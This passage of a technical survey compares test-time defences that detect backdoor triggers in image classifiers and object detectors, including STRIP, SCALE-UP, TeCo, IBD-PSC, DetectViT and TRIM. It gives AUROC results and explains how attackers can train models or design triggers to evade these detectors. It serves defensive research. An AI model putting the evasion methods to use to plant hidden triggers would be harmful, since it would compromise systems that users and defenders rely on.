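A distributed trigger can be either a single pattern that covers the whole image or several parts that must all be present. The two kinds have opposite consequences for STRIP.

A pattern that covers the whole image, such as the Hello Kitty picture from the previous section or the low-frequency trigger, can survive blending well. In Liu and colleagues' tests, STRIP's AUROC for the low-frequency trigger was between 0.912 and 0.995 on four datasets, and higher than for the BadNets patch on each. The trigger is a fixed pattern, so each blend contains it. It is also smooth and covers a large area, so a finely detailed held-out image may obscure less of it than of a small patch.

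Blending is more likely to break a trigger that needs several parts than to break any one of those parts. If each of the k parts survives a blend with probability p, independently of the others, the whole trigger survives with probability pᵏ. With four parts that each survive 80% of blends, the whole trigger survives about 41% of them (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

On Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with the small pattern, STRIP catches a typical trojaned image only if the trigger works in at least 71% of its blends. A trigger with one part that survives 80% of blends meets that threshold, but a trigger that needs four such parts falls far short. Each of the four parts would have to survive about 92% of blends for the whole trigger to work in 71%.

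Independence is a strong assumption, because a very bright held-out image is likely to obscure all the parts at once and a dark one may leave them all visible. The product rule gives a value between two limits. The whole trigger would survive 80% of blends if the four parts always survived or failed together, and 20% if no two parts ever failed in the same blend.

The attacker may also have trained the model so that any one of the parts is enough. A trigger with four interchangeable parts fails only when all four fail, so under the same assumptions it survives 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% of blends and is easier for STRIP to catch than a single patch. Predicting whether STRIP will catch a distributed trigger therefore requires knowing whether the model needs all the parts, not just how many there are.

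### What the tests found

Three papers measured STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against these kinds of triggers. The LIRA attack learns a nearly invisible pattern for each image. TaCT is a source-specific attack, and SSDT is both source-specific and input-specific.

| Trigger | Guo and colleagues, ResNet-34 | Liu and colleagues, PreActResNet18 | Liu and colleagues, MobileViT | Le and colleagues, ResNet-18 |
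|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.460 | 0.456 |
| ISSBA / SSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.379 | – |
| Input-aware | – | 0.283 | 0.390 | 0.987 |
| LIRA | – | 0.555 | 0.465 | – |
| TUAP | 0.671 | – | – | – |
| TaCT | – | – | – | 0.460 |
| SSDT | – | – | – | 0.492 |

The three groups agree closely on WaNet. On four networks, STRIP detected warped images no better than chance, and usually slightly worse. The results for ISSBA are similarly poor.

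These values evidently arise because the triggers, which worked on whole images, lost all or most of their effect in the blends. On Liu and colleagues' PreActResNet18, WaNet succeeded on 91% of trojaned images, SSBA on 97% and LIRA on 100%, so failed attacks were too rare to explain the values. If the 9% of WaNet images on which the attack failed had scored like clean ones and STRIP had separated all the others perfectly, the AUROC for WaNet would have been about 0.96.

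The last column needs care because Le and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.641 for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, whereas Guo and colleagues obtained 0.989. Le and colleagues' version of the test may therefore have been weak on that dataset. Their results on the German traffic signs (GTSRB) are easier to interpret because STRIP detected the ordinary BadNets patch there, with an AUROC of 0.953. It failed on the other three triggers, scoring 0.456 for WaNet, 0.425 for TaCT and 0.511 for SSDT, so the failures were due to the type of trigger.

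STRIP can detect some sophisticated attacks. Le and colleagues also tested Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, which are designed to make trojaned and clean images look alike in the network's internal activity. Defences that examine this activity can be less effective against them. STRIP uses only the network's outputs, and its AUROCs for the two attacks were 0.993 and 0.939 on GTSRB, and 0.821 and 0.910 on CIFAR-10.

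STRIP sometimes did better on other datasets. The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the four hardest attacks in their study.

| Dataset | Network | Input-aware | WaNet | LIRA | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | PreActResNet18 | 0.310 | 0.356 | 0.778 | 0.641 |
| GTSRB | MobileViT | 0.285 | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 0.249 | 0.485 | 0.589 | 0.685 |
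| CIFAR-100 | MobileViT | 0.430 | 0.479 | 0.609 | 0.808 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet18 | 0.430 | 0.681 | 0.511 | 0.767 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileViT | 0.421 | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet200 | WideResNet101-2 | 0.421 | 0.584 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ImageNet200 | Swin Transformer | 0.944 | 0.726 | 0.993 | 0.715 |

For SSBA, the AUROC rose from under 0.4 on CIFAR-10 to 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet, which is still weak for a filter. Guo and colleagues found less separation on Tiny ImageNet for both SSBA and WaNet. Their AUROCs for SSBA were 0.471 with ResNet-34 and 0.489 with VGG-19, and those for WaNet were 0.501 and 0.521. Both groups followed the published STRIP code, so the difference may come from how they trained the trojaned models.

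### Why some scores are reversed

Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.283 for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, which means the trojaned images usually had higher entropy than the clean ones. If blending had only destroyed the trigger, the two groups would have scored alike and the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

A trigger that only partly survives could produce this reversal. If a clean image of a dog is blended with an image of a ship, and the network divides its probability equally between the two classes, the entropy is 1 bit. If the dog image also carries a damaged trigger for the class "horse", the trigger could be too weak to determine the prediction but strong enough to make the network split its probability equally between all three classes. The entropy would then be 1.58 bits, so the trojaned image would have higher entropy than the clean one.

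*All-to-all* attacks provide some support for this explanation. In such an attack, the class that the trigger produces depends on the image's true class. It might be the class three places later in the list, for example. When STRIP blends a triggered image of class 5 with an image of class 20, the blend then contains evidence for classes 5, 20, 8 and 23. An equal split among these four classes has an entropy of 2 bits, twice that of a clean blend split equally between two classes.

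Liu and colleagues tested all-to-all versions of seven attacks on GTSRB with PreActResNet18. STRIP's average AUROC was 0.393, compared with 0.690 for the ordinary versions on the same dataset and network. They say STRIP makes "contrary predictions" in this setting. The average includes attacks such as BadNets, which STRIP detects fairly well when there is a single target class. Even when the trigger survives every blend, the prediction can change because it also depends on the rest of the picture.

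The way these attacks alter the network may also contribute. Guo and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that ISSBA and WaNet can make networks trained on CIFAR-10 sensitive to noisy or unusual images. Blends are unusual images, so this sensitivity affects clean and trojaned inputs alike and would not by itself make predictions less certain for trojaned inputs than for clean ones. But the blends of a trojaned input also contain remains of the trigger, which could have that effect if they act as extra noise. No one has established how much each effect contributes.

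### Whether to flag high scores too

BackdoorBench's rule, which flags both tails, could catch some of these reversed cases. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of trojaned images that three rules would catch, each with a total FRR of 1%. The estimate assumes that clean and trojaned scores follow normal curves of equal width, spaced to match the AUROCs that Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for the low-frequency trigger (0.973) and the input-aware trigger (0.283).

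| Clean scores in the flagged range | Low-frequency trigger caught | Input-aware trigger caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Lowest 0.5% and highest 0.5% | 56% | 4% |
| Highest 1% | 0% | 6.5% |

Using both tails, the defender catches 4% of the input-aware triggers instead of almost none, but detection of the low-frequency trigger falls by ten percentage points. Raising the total FRR to 5% would increase detection of the input-aware trigger to only about 13%. An AUROC of 0.283 is clearly different from chance, but most trojaned scores lie within the normal range of clean ones.

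Real scores may not be normally distributed. If an attack gave its inputs tightly clustered, very high scores, the upper threshold would catch far more of them. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, where Guo and colleagues measured 0.475, flagging both tails would help only if the warped images tended to score at the extremes. The defender cannot check this without trojaned samples, so an upper threshold is at best an easy precaution.

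### When STRIP catches input-specific triggers

Liu and colleagues found an exception to STRIP's poor results. On ImageNet200 with a Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches, STRIP scored 0.944 against the input-aware attack and 0.993 against LIRA. With WideResNet101-2 on the same dataset, it scored 0.421 and 0.693.

Liu and colleagues repeated these experiments twice with different random seeds, and the results changed little. With the Swin Transformer, the AUROC stayed between 0.936 and 0.939 for the input-aware attack and was 0.994 both times for LIRA. With WideResNet101-2, it was 0.423 and 0.383 for the input-aware attack, and 0.696 and 0.684 for LIRA. They do not identify the mechanism.

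Differences in attack success rate explain little of the gap. The input-aware attack succeeded on 99.9% of trojaned images with the Swin Transformer and on 82% with WideResNet101-2. If the 18% that failed had scored like clean images and STRIP had detected all the rest, the AUROC would still have been about 0.91. LIRA succeeded on 100% of images with both networks. Using the Swin Transformer does not make STRIP effective in general, since the AUROCs for WaNet and SSBA on that network were only 0.726 and 0.715.

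Le and colleagues' result for the input-aware attack is a second exception, this time without a transformer. With a ResNet-18, STRIP scored 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.998 on GTSRB, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured 0.283 and 0.310 on the same datasets with the closely related PreActResNet18. The attack succeeded on nearly every image in Le and colleagues' models.

This gap could come from a difference in what the networks learned. If Le and colleagues' models responded to the computed patterns on any image, the trigger acted like an ordinary strong one, even though it was input-specific in form. Blending would have disrupted the trigger in Liu and colleagues' models if they required the pattern to match its image. The same reasoning could apply to the Swin Transformer. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by swapping triggers between images. Until someone does, an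 attack's name is not enough to predict whether STRIP will detect it.

### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

Blending can also disable a source-specific trigger, because the held-out image may belong to a class on which the trigger has no effect. The prediction may then vary with the held-out image, as it would for a clean input.

Gao and colleagues tested a trigger meant to work only on images from chosen source classes in CIFAR-10, and they concede that STRIP is not effective against it. The trigger was a small pattern, the target class was "horse", and seven of the other nine classes were sources. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of images from the source classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which were not sources, so the trigger's effect was largely confined to the chosen classes.

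They then scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 trojaned images from the source classes. The two entropy distributions looked different, and images with extremely low entropy were more likely to be trojaned. Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender with some trojaned samples could probably detect the attack by studying the scores offline, but STRIP is designed for a defender who has none.

This was a mild version of the attack because seven of the ten classes were source classes. Most held-out images therefore come from a class on which the trigger works, and another tenth are horses, the target class. Only ships and trucks, a fifth of the held-out images if all classes are equally common, counteract the trigger. If the attack had a single source class, nine blends out of ten would use an image from a different class.

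STRIP also performed poorly in later measurements. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.601 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.617 on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues measured AUROCs below 0.5 for TaCT on both of their datasets, although the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images. TaCT requires only poisoned training data, so an attacker can evade STRIP in this way without controlling the training process.

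Gao and colleagues exclude source-specific triggers from their threat model and give two reasons why attackers might avoid them. An attacker who wants to affect only particular inputs can instead use adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model that has not been tampered with. And in federated learning, where many participants train one model on their own data, an attacker cannot alter other participants' examples from the remaining classes.

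The first reason is not very convincing for physical attacks. An attacker usually has to compute an adversarial example for each input, whereas one sticker could work on every stop sign. An attacker using the sticker would not need it to affect other signs. The second reason does not apply to a supplier who trains the whole model, the situation Gao and colleagues use to motivate STRIP.

### Attackers who train against the entropy score

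STRIP's method is public, so an attacker can train a model to evade it. Gao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with the large pattern. Their model gave clean and trojaned inputs similar entropy scores, which removed the difference that STRIP relies on. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of trojaned images, and the model classified 86.61% of clean images correctly, less than one percentage point below the ordinary trojaned model.

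Gao and colleagues reply that the manipulation visibly changes the scores of clean images. These scores were always above 3.0 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, whereas clean images averaged 1.11 bits on the ordinary model with the same trigger. A network that divides its probability equally among eight classes scores 3.0 bits, so the manipulated model was close to guessing on every blend. The clean scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and the researchers saw the same abnormality on GTSRB.

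This check needs no extra measurements, because STRIP already requires clean scores to set its threshold. It can flag the model as suspect, but the defender still can't tell which inputs carry the trigger. The defender also needs to know roughly what scores are normal. Clean averages varied from 0.19 to 1.11 bits across Gao and colleagues' main tests, so only a large deviation would stand out.

An attacker can avoid leaving this trace. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, reported a trojaned digit classifier with nearly identical score distributions for clean and trojaned inputs and no abnormal clean scores. A defender who finds normal clean scores can therefore rule out the cruder manipulation, but cannot assume that a trojaned input would score lower than a clean one.

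## Tests that use other perturbations of the image

Other tests brighten the image, blur it, or replace parts of it instead of blending it with another image, and some leave it unchanged and alter the model. Most of them measure something other than entropy. These choices determine which triggers still work after the perturbation, and therefore which attacks a test can catch.

### Brightening the image

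SCALE-UP, the brightness test by Guo and colleagues, builds on an earlier finding that making a trigger's pixels brighter does not weaken the attack and sometimes strengthens it. The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the test brightens the whole image:

1. It records the class that the model predicts for the original image.
2. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, and separately by 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any result above the maximum.
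3. It runs the model on the five brightened copies.
4. It computes the share of copies that keep the original class, called the *scaled prediction consistency* (SPC).
5. It flags the image if the SPC is above a threshold.

If four of the five copies keep the original class, the SPC is 0.8. The test uses only the model's predicted labels, and its basic version needs no clean samples.

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value of 85 or more into 255. Multiplying by 11 does the same to every value of 24 or more, which leaves detail only in the darkest parts of the picture. Guo and colleagues found that, on trojaned models, as the multiplier rose, confidence in the original class fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for trojaned ones. On a model without a trojan, it fell for both.

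With five copies, the SPC can take only six values, which limits the choice of threshold. If 20% of clean images keep their class in all five copies, any threshold that flags images at all has a false rejection rate (FRR) of at least 20%. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured SCALE-UP's false alarms on CIFAR-10 under eight attacks in *IBD-PSC*. SCALE-UP flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class. The rate may be higher for the target class because a trojaned model tends to assign nearly blank images to that class, so clean images that already belong there keep their label.

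### The correction for differences between classes

Guo and colleagues offer a second version for defenders who have clean samples from every class. For each class, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the SPC, and then adjusts the score of an incoming image according to its predicted class. The paper prints the adjustment as

NSPC(x) = SPC(x) − μ / σ,

whereas the usual way to standardise a score is (SPC(x) − μ) / σ.

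The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose clean images of cats have a mean SPC of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and clean images of trucks have a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An SPC of 0.8 is then 0.67 standard deviations above the mean for a cat, which is ordinary, but 6 standard deviations above it for a truck. The printed formula gives −1.2 in both cases because μ / σ is 2 for both classes, so it doesn't correct for the difference between them.

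The obvious explanation is a missing pair of brackets, and the printed formula for σ has a similar slip, since it subtracts the mean SPC from the image instead of from the image's SPC. However, the paper also says that the method automatically balances the "two terms" of the adjustment to put them on the same level, which fits the printed version better. Guo and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who reimplements the test should check the calculation there.

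The correction raised the average AUROC over six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. It used 100 clean images per class, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

### A theorem with a strong condition

Guo and colleagues also prove that a trojaned image keeps the target class at every multiplier n ≥ 1, but they prove it for a simplified model. In place of a neural network, they use kernel regression, which predicts by a weighted vote of all the training examples. For an input z, the training example xᵢ has the weight

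K(z, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖z − xᵢ‖²),

where γ is a positive constant, so examples close to z count for more.

The proof compares each clean training image with a poisoned version that differs only in the trigger area. If the brightened trojaned image is closer to the poisoned version, that version counts for more in the prediction. The poisoned images together then outweigh the clean ones if there are as many of them, so the theorem describes the limit in which the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean samples. In the experiments, only 5% to 10% of the training images were poisoned.

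Let t be the value of a trigger pixel, xᵢ the value of the same pixel in the clean image, and δ = t − xᵢ. The brightened trigger pixel is nt. Its squared distance from the clean pixel, minus its squared distance from the original trigger pixel, is

(nt − xᵢ)² − (nt − t)² = δ² + 2(n − 1)δt.

The proof requires this expression to be positive when summed over the trigger. The first term on the right is never negative, but the second can be. Guo and colleagues assume that the second term averages about zero. A dark trigger on bright images breaks this assumption. With t = 0.2, xᵢ = 0.6 and n = 3, the brightened trigger pixel is 0.6, the same as the clean pixel, and the expression equals −0.16.

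The theorem also ignores the cut-off at maximum brightness. It covers only fixed patterns that the attacker pastes or blends into the image, so it does not explain why the test works on warps. The test also requires clean images to change class when brightened, and the theorem does not show that they do.

Guo and colleagues interpret the condition more loosely, to mean that the network has overfitted its poisoned samples. They warn that detection may become much worse when the attack success rate is low. They also found that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, where they suspect that networks also overfit the clean images.

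### Comparing many kinds of damage

TeCo, the test by Liu and colleagues, uses 15 standard image corruptions, including several kinds of blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity level at which the predicted class changes, or 6 if the class never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and a high score suggests that the input is trojaned.

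The table shows two invented images and, for brevity, five corruptions.

| Image | Level at which the class first changes | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Trojaned | 6, 1, 6, 2, 6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

For the trojaned image, the squared distances from the mean add up to 24.8. Dividing by 5 gives 4.96, whose square root is about 2.2. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 for defenders without clean data. With that threshold, the test flags the second image and passes the first.

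TeCo flags an input when its robustness varies across types of corruption, whereas STRIP flags one when its prediction stays stable, and the same trigger can cause both. STRIP applies a single kind of perturbation, which changes the prediction for a clean image but not for one with an ordinary trigger. TeCo compares several kinds of corruption, and few triggers survive them all. For instance, a small patch may withstand a change of contrast at every level but disappear under the mildest blur. In the measurements by Liu and colleagues, clean images lost their correct class at more similar severities across the types of corruption.

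If a trigger survived every corruption, its recorded levels would all be 6, with a standard deviation of 0, so TeCo would miss it, whereas STRIP should catch it easily. TeCo would also miss a trigger so fragile that every corruption destroyed it at level 1. It detects triggers that withstand some corruptions better than others, and Liu and colleagues found this uneven pattern in all five attacks they examined for it. They suspect that the network learns the trigger as a shortcut to the target class, and that this shortcut does not withstand every kind of corruption.

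### Scaling the model instead of the image

Hou and colleagues trace some of SCALE-UP's errors to the limited range of pixel values. A clean image that is already mostly black and white hardly changes when brightened, so its predicted class stays the same and SCALE-UP wrongly flags it. When the trigger in a trojaned image is a white square, brightening turns the area around it white too, and the trigger disappears.

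Their own test, IBD-PSC, changes the network's batch-normalisation layers instead of the image. These layers standardise their input signals, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. IBD-PSC increases both numbers by 50%. It scales the last layer first, then adds earlier layers one at a time until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of a set of clean samples. It then prepares five altered networks, each with one more scaled layer than the one before.

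An image's score is the average probability that the five networks assign to the class the original network predicted. On a trojaned model, this probability stays high for trojaned images and drops for clean ones, so the test flags any image that scores above 0.9. The learned parameters have no upper limit, so scaling them does not clip any values.

IBD-PSC requires full access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial prediction services. It also needs batch-normalisation layers, which most transformers lack. In the eight attacks for which Hou and colleagues counted SCALE-UP's false alarms, IBD-PSC flagged 0.6% to 10% of clean images from non-target classes. It flagged under 5% of clean target-class images in five of the attacks, but 17% for ISSBA, 18% for the blended trigger and 69% for WaNet.

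### Detection by type of trigger

The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues' column is for PreActResNet18. BATT's trigger is a spatial transformation of the image, such as a rotation.

| Trigger | SCALE-UP (Guo and colleagues) | SCALE-UP (Hou and colleagues) | TeCo (Liu and colleagues) | TeCo (Hou and colleagues) | IBD-PSC (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.911 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
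| Blended | – | 0.644 | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.998 |
| Low-frequency | – | – | 0.939 | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | – | – | – | – |
| Physical | 0.969 | 0.969 | – | 0.748 | 0.972 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | – | – | – | – |
| Input-aware | – | 0.967 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA / SSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| LIRA | – | – | 0.953 | – | – |
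| BATT | – | 0.959 | – | 0.914 | 0.999 |

All three tests detected WaNet and ISSBA better than STRIP, which did no better than chance on either. SCALE-UP also scored 0.971 against a source-specific trigger on CIFAR-10 and 0.936 on Tiny ImageNet, where STRIP scored about 0.6. SCALE-UP brightens the image without adding a second one, so it cannot mix in a class on which the trigger has no effect.

The two measurements of SCALE-UP against WaNet, 0.918 and 0.672, differ widely. In some of their experiments, Guo and colleagues added poisoned images aimed at other classes, because WaNet and ISSBA can otherwise make a network unusually sensitive to noisy images. This difference in training could explain part of the gap.

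SCALE-UP did worse still when Hou and colleagues tested it on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its AUROC was 0.563 for WaNet, 0.531 for the blended trigger and 0.322 for the input-aware trigger. The last figure means that it usually scored clean images as more suspicious than trojaned ones. TeCo scored above 0.9 on all three attacks, but only 0.690 on BATT. IBD-PSC scored at least 0.967 on all seven attacks in the comparison.

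TeCo can have difficulty detecting simple patches. On CIFAR-10 with MobileViT, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.682 for BadNets, compared with 0.913 for WaNet and 0.964 for LIRA. On their other four datasets, the AUROC for BadNets was between 0.869 and 0.987.

These comparisons favour the newest test partly because its inventors ran them. Hou and colleagues' retests are not fully independent of SCALE-UP either, since Yiming Li co-wrote both papers.

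### A comparison on vision transformers

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the SCALE-UP or TeCo papers, reports weaker results for both tests on vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and weigh the patches against one another. All three attacks in the table use patch triggers that the attacker optimised for these networks. PatchProc is an older test that alters the image patch by patch and looks for changes in the predicted class.

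| Test | BadViT: AUROC | BadViT: false alarms | TrojViT: AUROC | TrojViT: false alarms | BadCLIP: AUROC | BadCLIP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.63 | 62% | 0.51 | 52% | 0.89 | 40% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.81 | 31% | 0.74 | 42% | 0.66 | 65% |
| PatchProc | 0.89 | 18% | 0.85 | 21% | 0.82 | 27% |
| DetectViT | 1.00 | 1.6% | 0.95 | 5.9% | 1.00 | 0.2% |

Huang and colleagues also propose their own test, DetectViT, which does not perturb the image. A vision transformer has many attention heads, each of which weights the image patches differently, and on clean images they concentrate on different areas. A conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all the heads to one spot, while a faint trigger over the whole image makes some heads focus narrowly and others broadly. DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either measure is more than three standard deviations above its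 mean for clean images.

As with STRIP, a normal curve fit the tail of the clean scores poorly. Under that curve, each threshold would flag about 0.1% of clean images. The actual FRR was as high as 5.9%, and it rose to 20% in one setting that used 64 photographs of food as the clean samples.

The fourth attack in the study, BadVision, targets a model that writes captions. SCALE-UP, TeCo and PatchProc could not run on it because free text has no predicted class to compare. DetectViT caught 96% of the trojaned images with an FRR of 3%.

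### Access and cost

| Test | What the defender must see | Clean samples | Extra model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Needed | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Predicted class | None, or some from every class | 5 |
| TeCo | Predicted class | None | Up to 75 |
| IBD-PSC | All the model's weights | 100 | 5, on altered models |
| DetectViT | Attention weights | 64 to 128, from any source | None |

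A defender who has no clean samples can compute a SCALE-UP or TeCo score but has to guess the threshold. Guessing can reduce accuracy considerably, as in the earlier results for TeCo with a fixed threshold.

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP slows prediction by only about 5%, because their graphics processor handles the copies in one batch. The overhead was larger on the transformers, where Huang and colleagues timed SCALE-UP at 0.025 to 0.070 seconds per image. That is about two to four times as long as DetectViT, which spends most of its time on one ordinary pass through the model.

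TeCo took 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image in the same study, over a hundred times as long as DetectViT. Producing the corrupted images is slow, particularly the blurred ones. TeCo rarely needs all 75 model runs, because it stops raising the severity of each corruption once the class changes, but it needs nearly that many for an image whose class stays the same under most corruptions. Liu and colleagues found that a lower maximum severity usually made little difference to detection. With a maximum of 1, the test needs 15 corrupted images.

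### Attackers who know the test

Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 to evade SCALE-UP, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, small amounts of random noise sharply reduced the success rate of this modified attack, while hardly affecting the ordinary attack, so a defender could add noise to incoming images as a second defence. Guo and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade both defences.

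Liu and colleagues did the same for TeCo, using three settings that weighted evasion differently. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but this evasion had serious drawbacks for the attacker.

| Trigger and setting | TeCo's AUROC | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ordinary | 0.911 | 95% | 92% |
| BadNets, weak evasion | 0.675 | 30% | 85% |
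| BadNets, medium evasion | 0.657 | 37% | 80% |
| BadNets, strong evasion | 0.576 | 74% | 51% |
| SSBA, ordinary | 0.868 | 97% | 93% |
| SSBA, weak evasion | 0.591 | 92% | 90% |

The "weak evasion" row for BadNets may not show evasion. If the 70% of trojaned images on which the attack failed scored like clean ones, and TeCo separated the other 30% perfectly, the AUROC would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, slightly below the measured value. Under strong evasion, the attack does get past the test, but a customer would notice a model that misclassifies half of clean images.

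SSBA is a more serious case. TeCo's AUROC fell to 0.591, while the attacker lost about five percentage points of attack success and three of clean accuracy. The drop in AUROC is too large for failed attacks to explain. The same attack worked less well on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC was 0.910 and 0.914.

IBD-PSC held up better in tests by Hou and colleagues, who developed it. Its AUROC stayed above 0.97 for BadNets and BATT and was lowest for WaNet, at 0.819. They credit the step that chooses which layers to scale, because it usually picks a different set from the one the attacker trained against. An attacker could hide BadCLIP from DetectViT almost completely, but doing so cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 15%.

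### Replacing parts of the image

If a trigger occupies a small area, the defender can also move or remove it. *SentiNet* (2018) uses tools developed to explain what networks respond to in order to find the most influential regions of an image. It then pastes those regions onto clean images and compares the model's behaviour on the altered images with its known behaviour on clean ones. A stop sign pasted onto other pictures can also change some predictions, so the defender looks for regions with unusually strong control over the result. SentiNet needs access to the network's internals and, as Liu and colleagues classify it, works only for triggers that the attacker can reuse on any image.

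NEO, an early black-box test, covers random areas of the image with the dominant colour and checks whether the prediction changes, according to Liu and colleagues. It can detect only compact triggers, and a flat block of colour may itself affect the prediction.

TRIM, the method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduced in September 2026, chooses and fills the regions more carefully:

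1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM discards regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background.
3. For each remaining region, it fills in the area with plausible content and runs the classifier on the result.
4. If the predicted class changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
5. It fills in all suspicious regions of the original image together and uses the classifier's prediction for the repaired image.

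STRIP and SCALE-UP treat a prediction as suspicious if it stays the same when the image is perturbed, whereas TRIM marks a region of the image if filling it in changes the prediction. TRIM needs only predicted classes and no clean samples. It also returns a corrected prediction, while STRIP can only flag the input. This would suit a self-driving car, which cannot simply reject a road sign.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report how often the attack still succeeds after the repair rather than an AUROC, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of the other tests.

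| CIFAR-10 trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.2% | 3.3% | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| Blended | 100% | 6.1% | 91.0% | 87.9% |
| Physical | 100% | 4.7% | 93.7% | 84.5% |
| Label-consistent | 99.0% | 1.2% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.6% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| Input-aware | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6% | 86.0% |

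Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 to 9.5 percentage points because the repair sometimes removes part of a genuine object. The lower accuracy affects every user, though most will never encounter a trigger.

The result for the blended trigger may not apply to blended patterns that cover the whole image. The paper describes the triggers in its main comparison as three pixels by three. If this includes the blended one, it was a faint patch. The rule in step 2 would prevent TRIM from testing a single region large enough to contain a full-image pattern. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the drop in the "dynamic" attack's success rate to 5.9% is weak evidence that the method works, because the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of images before any defence.

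Replacing one region at a time can also miss redundant triggers. If either of two patches is enough to produce the target class, replacing only one doesn't change the prediction, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a dominant trigger can hide a weaker one in this way. Redundancy tends to help STRIP, because a trigger with interchangeable parts is more likely to survive blending.

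The running time depends on how TRIM fills in the regions. A simple algorithm takes about 0.02 seconds per region, while a diffusion model, which produces more realistic content for large photographs, takes 5.9 seconds. ImageNet-10 pictures had about 50 candidate regions each. To save time, TRIM stores a description of every region it has examined and reuses the result for similar ones. After 1,000 images, it still had to fill in 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10. Reusing results can also carry an error over to later images.

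### Object detectors

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence for each object it finds in a picture, so STRIP has no single prediction to score. A trigger can make the detector report an object that isn't there, overlook one that is, or misclassify everything in view. An adaptation of STRIP called Detector Cleanse overlays clean image features on each detected object and measures the entropy of the predictions. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize Detector Cleanse for requiring the defender to know the details of the attack.

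TRACE applies two perturbations and interprets their results in opposite ways. The first changes the background. Object detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a clean object varies with the scene around it, whereas a trigger that produces a false object works almost anywhere. TRACE faintly blends a series of background pictures into the image and computes the variance of the detector's confidence in each object. The lowest variance is the image's score, and a low score is suspicious. In one demonstration with 50 backgrounds at 15% opacity, a trigger that the detector reported as a person had a variance of only 0.008.

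Some genuine objects are just as stable. A stop sign always has the same shape and colour, so a detector recognises it in any setting. TRACE therefore compares stable objects with reference pictures of their class and ignores any object that looks similar enough to them. An attacker might exploit this exemption by designing a trigger that resembles one of the reference pictures.

The first perturbation cannot detect a trigger that makes objects disappear, because the detector returns no box whose confidence could be measured. For this case, TRACE adds small foreground objects to the image. Such a trigger also suppresses detections in the area around it, so the results vary more than they would for a clean image. High variance therefore indicates a trigger in this test.

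Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on three datasets and report an AUROC 30% higher than existing defences. Those defences include SCALE-UP and TeCo, which change all pixels the same way and so treat the objects and the much larger background alike. TRACE needs no training data and no access to the model's weights, but it needs public background and foreground pictures, and the detector has to process every altered version of the image.

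## Text and speech classifiers

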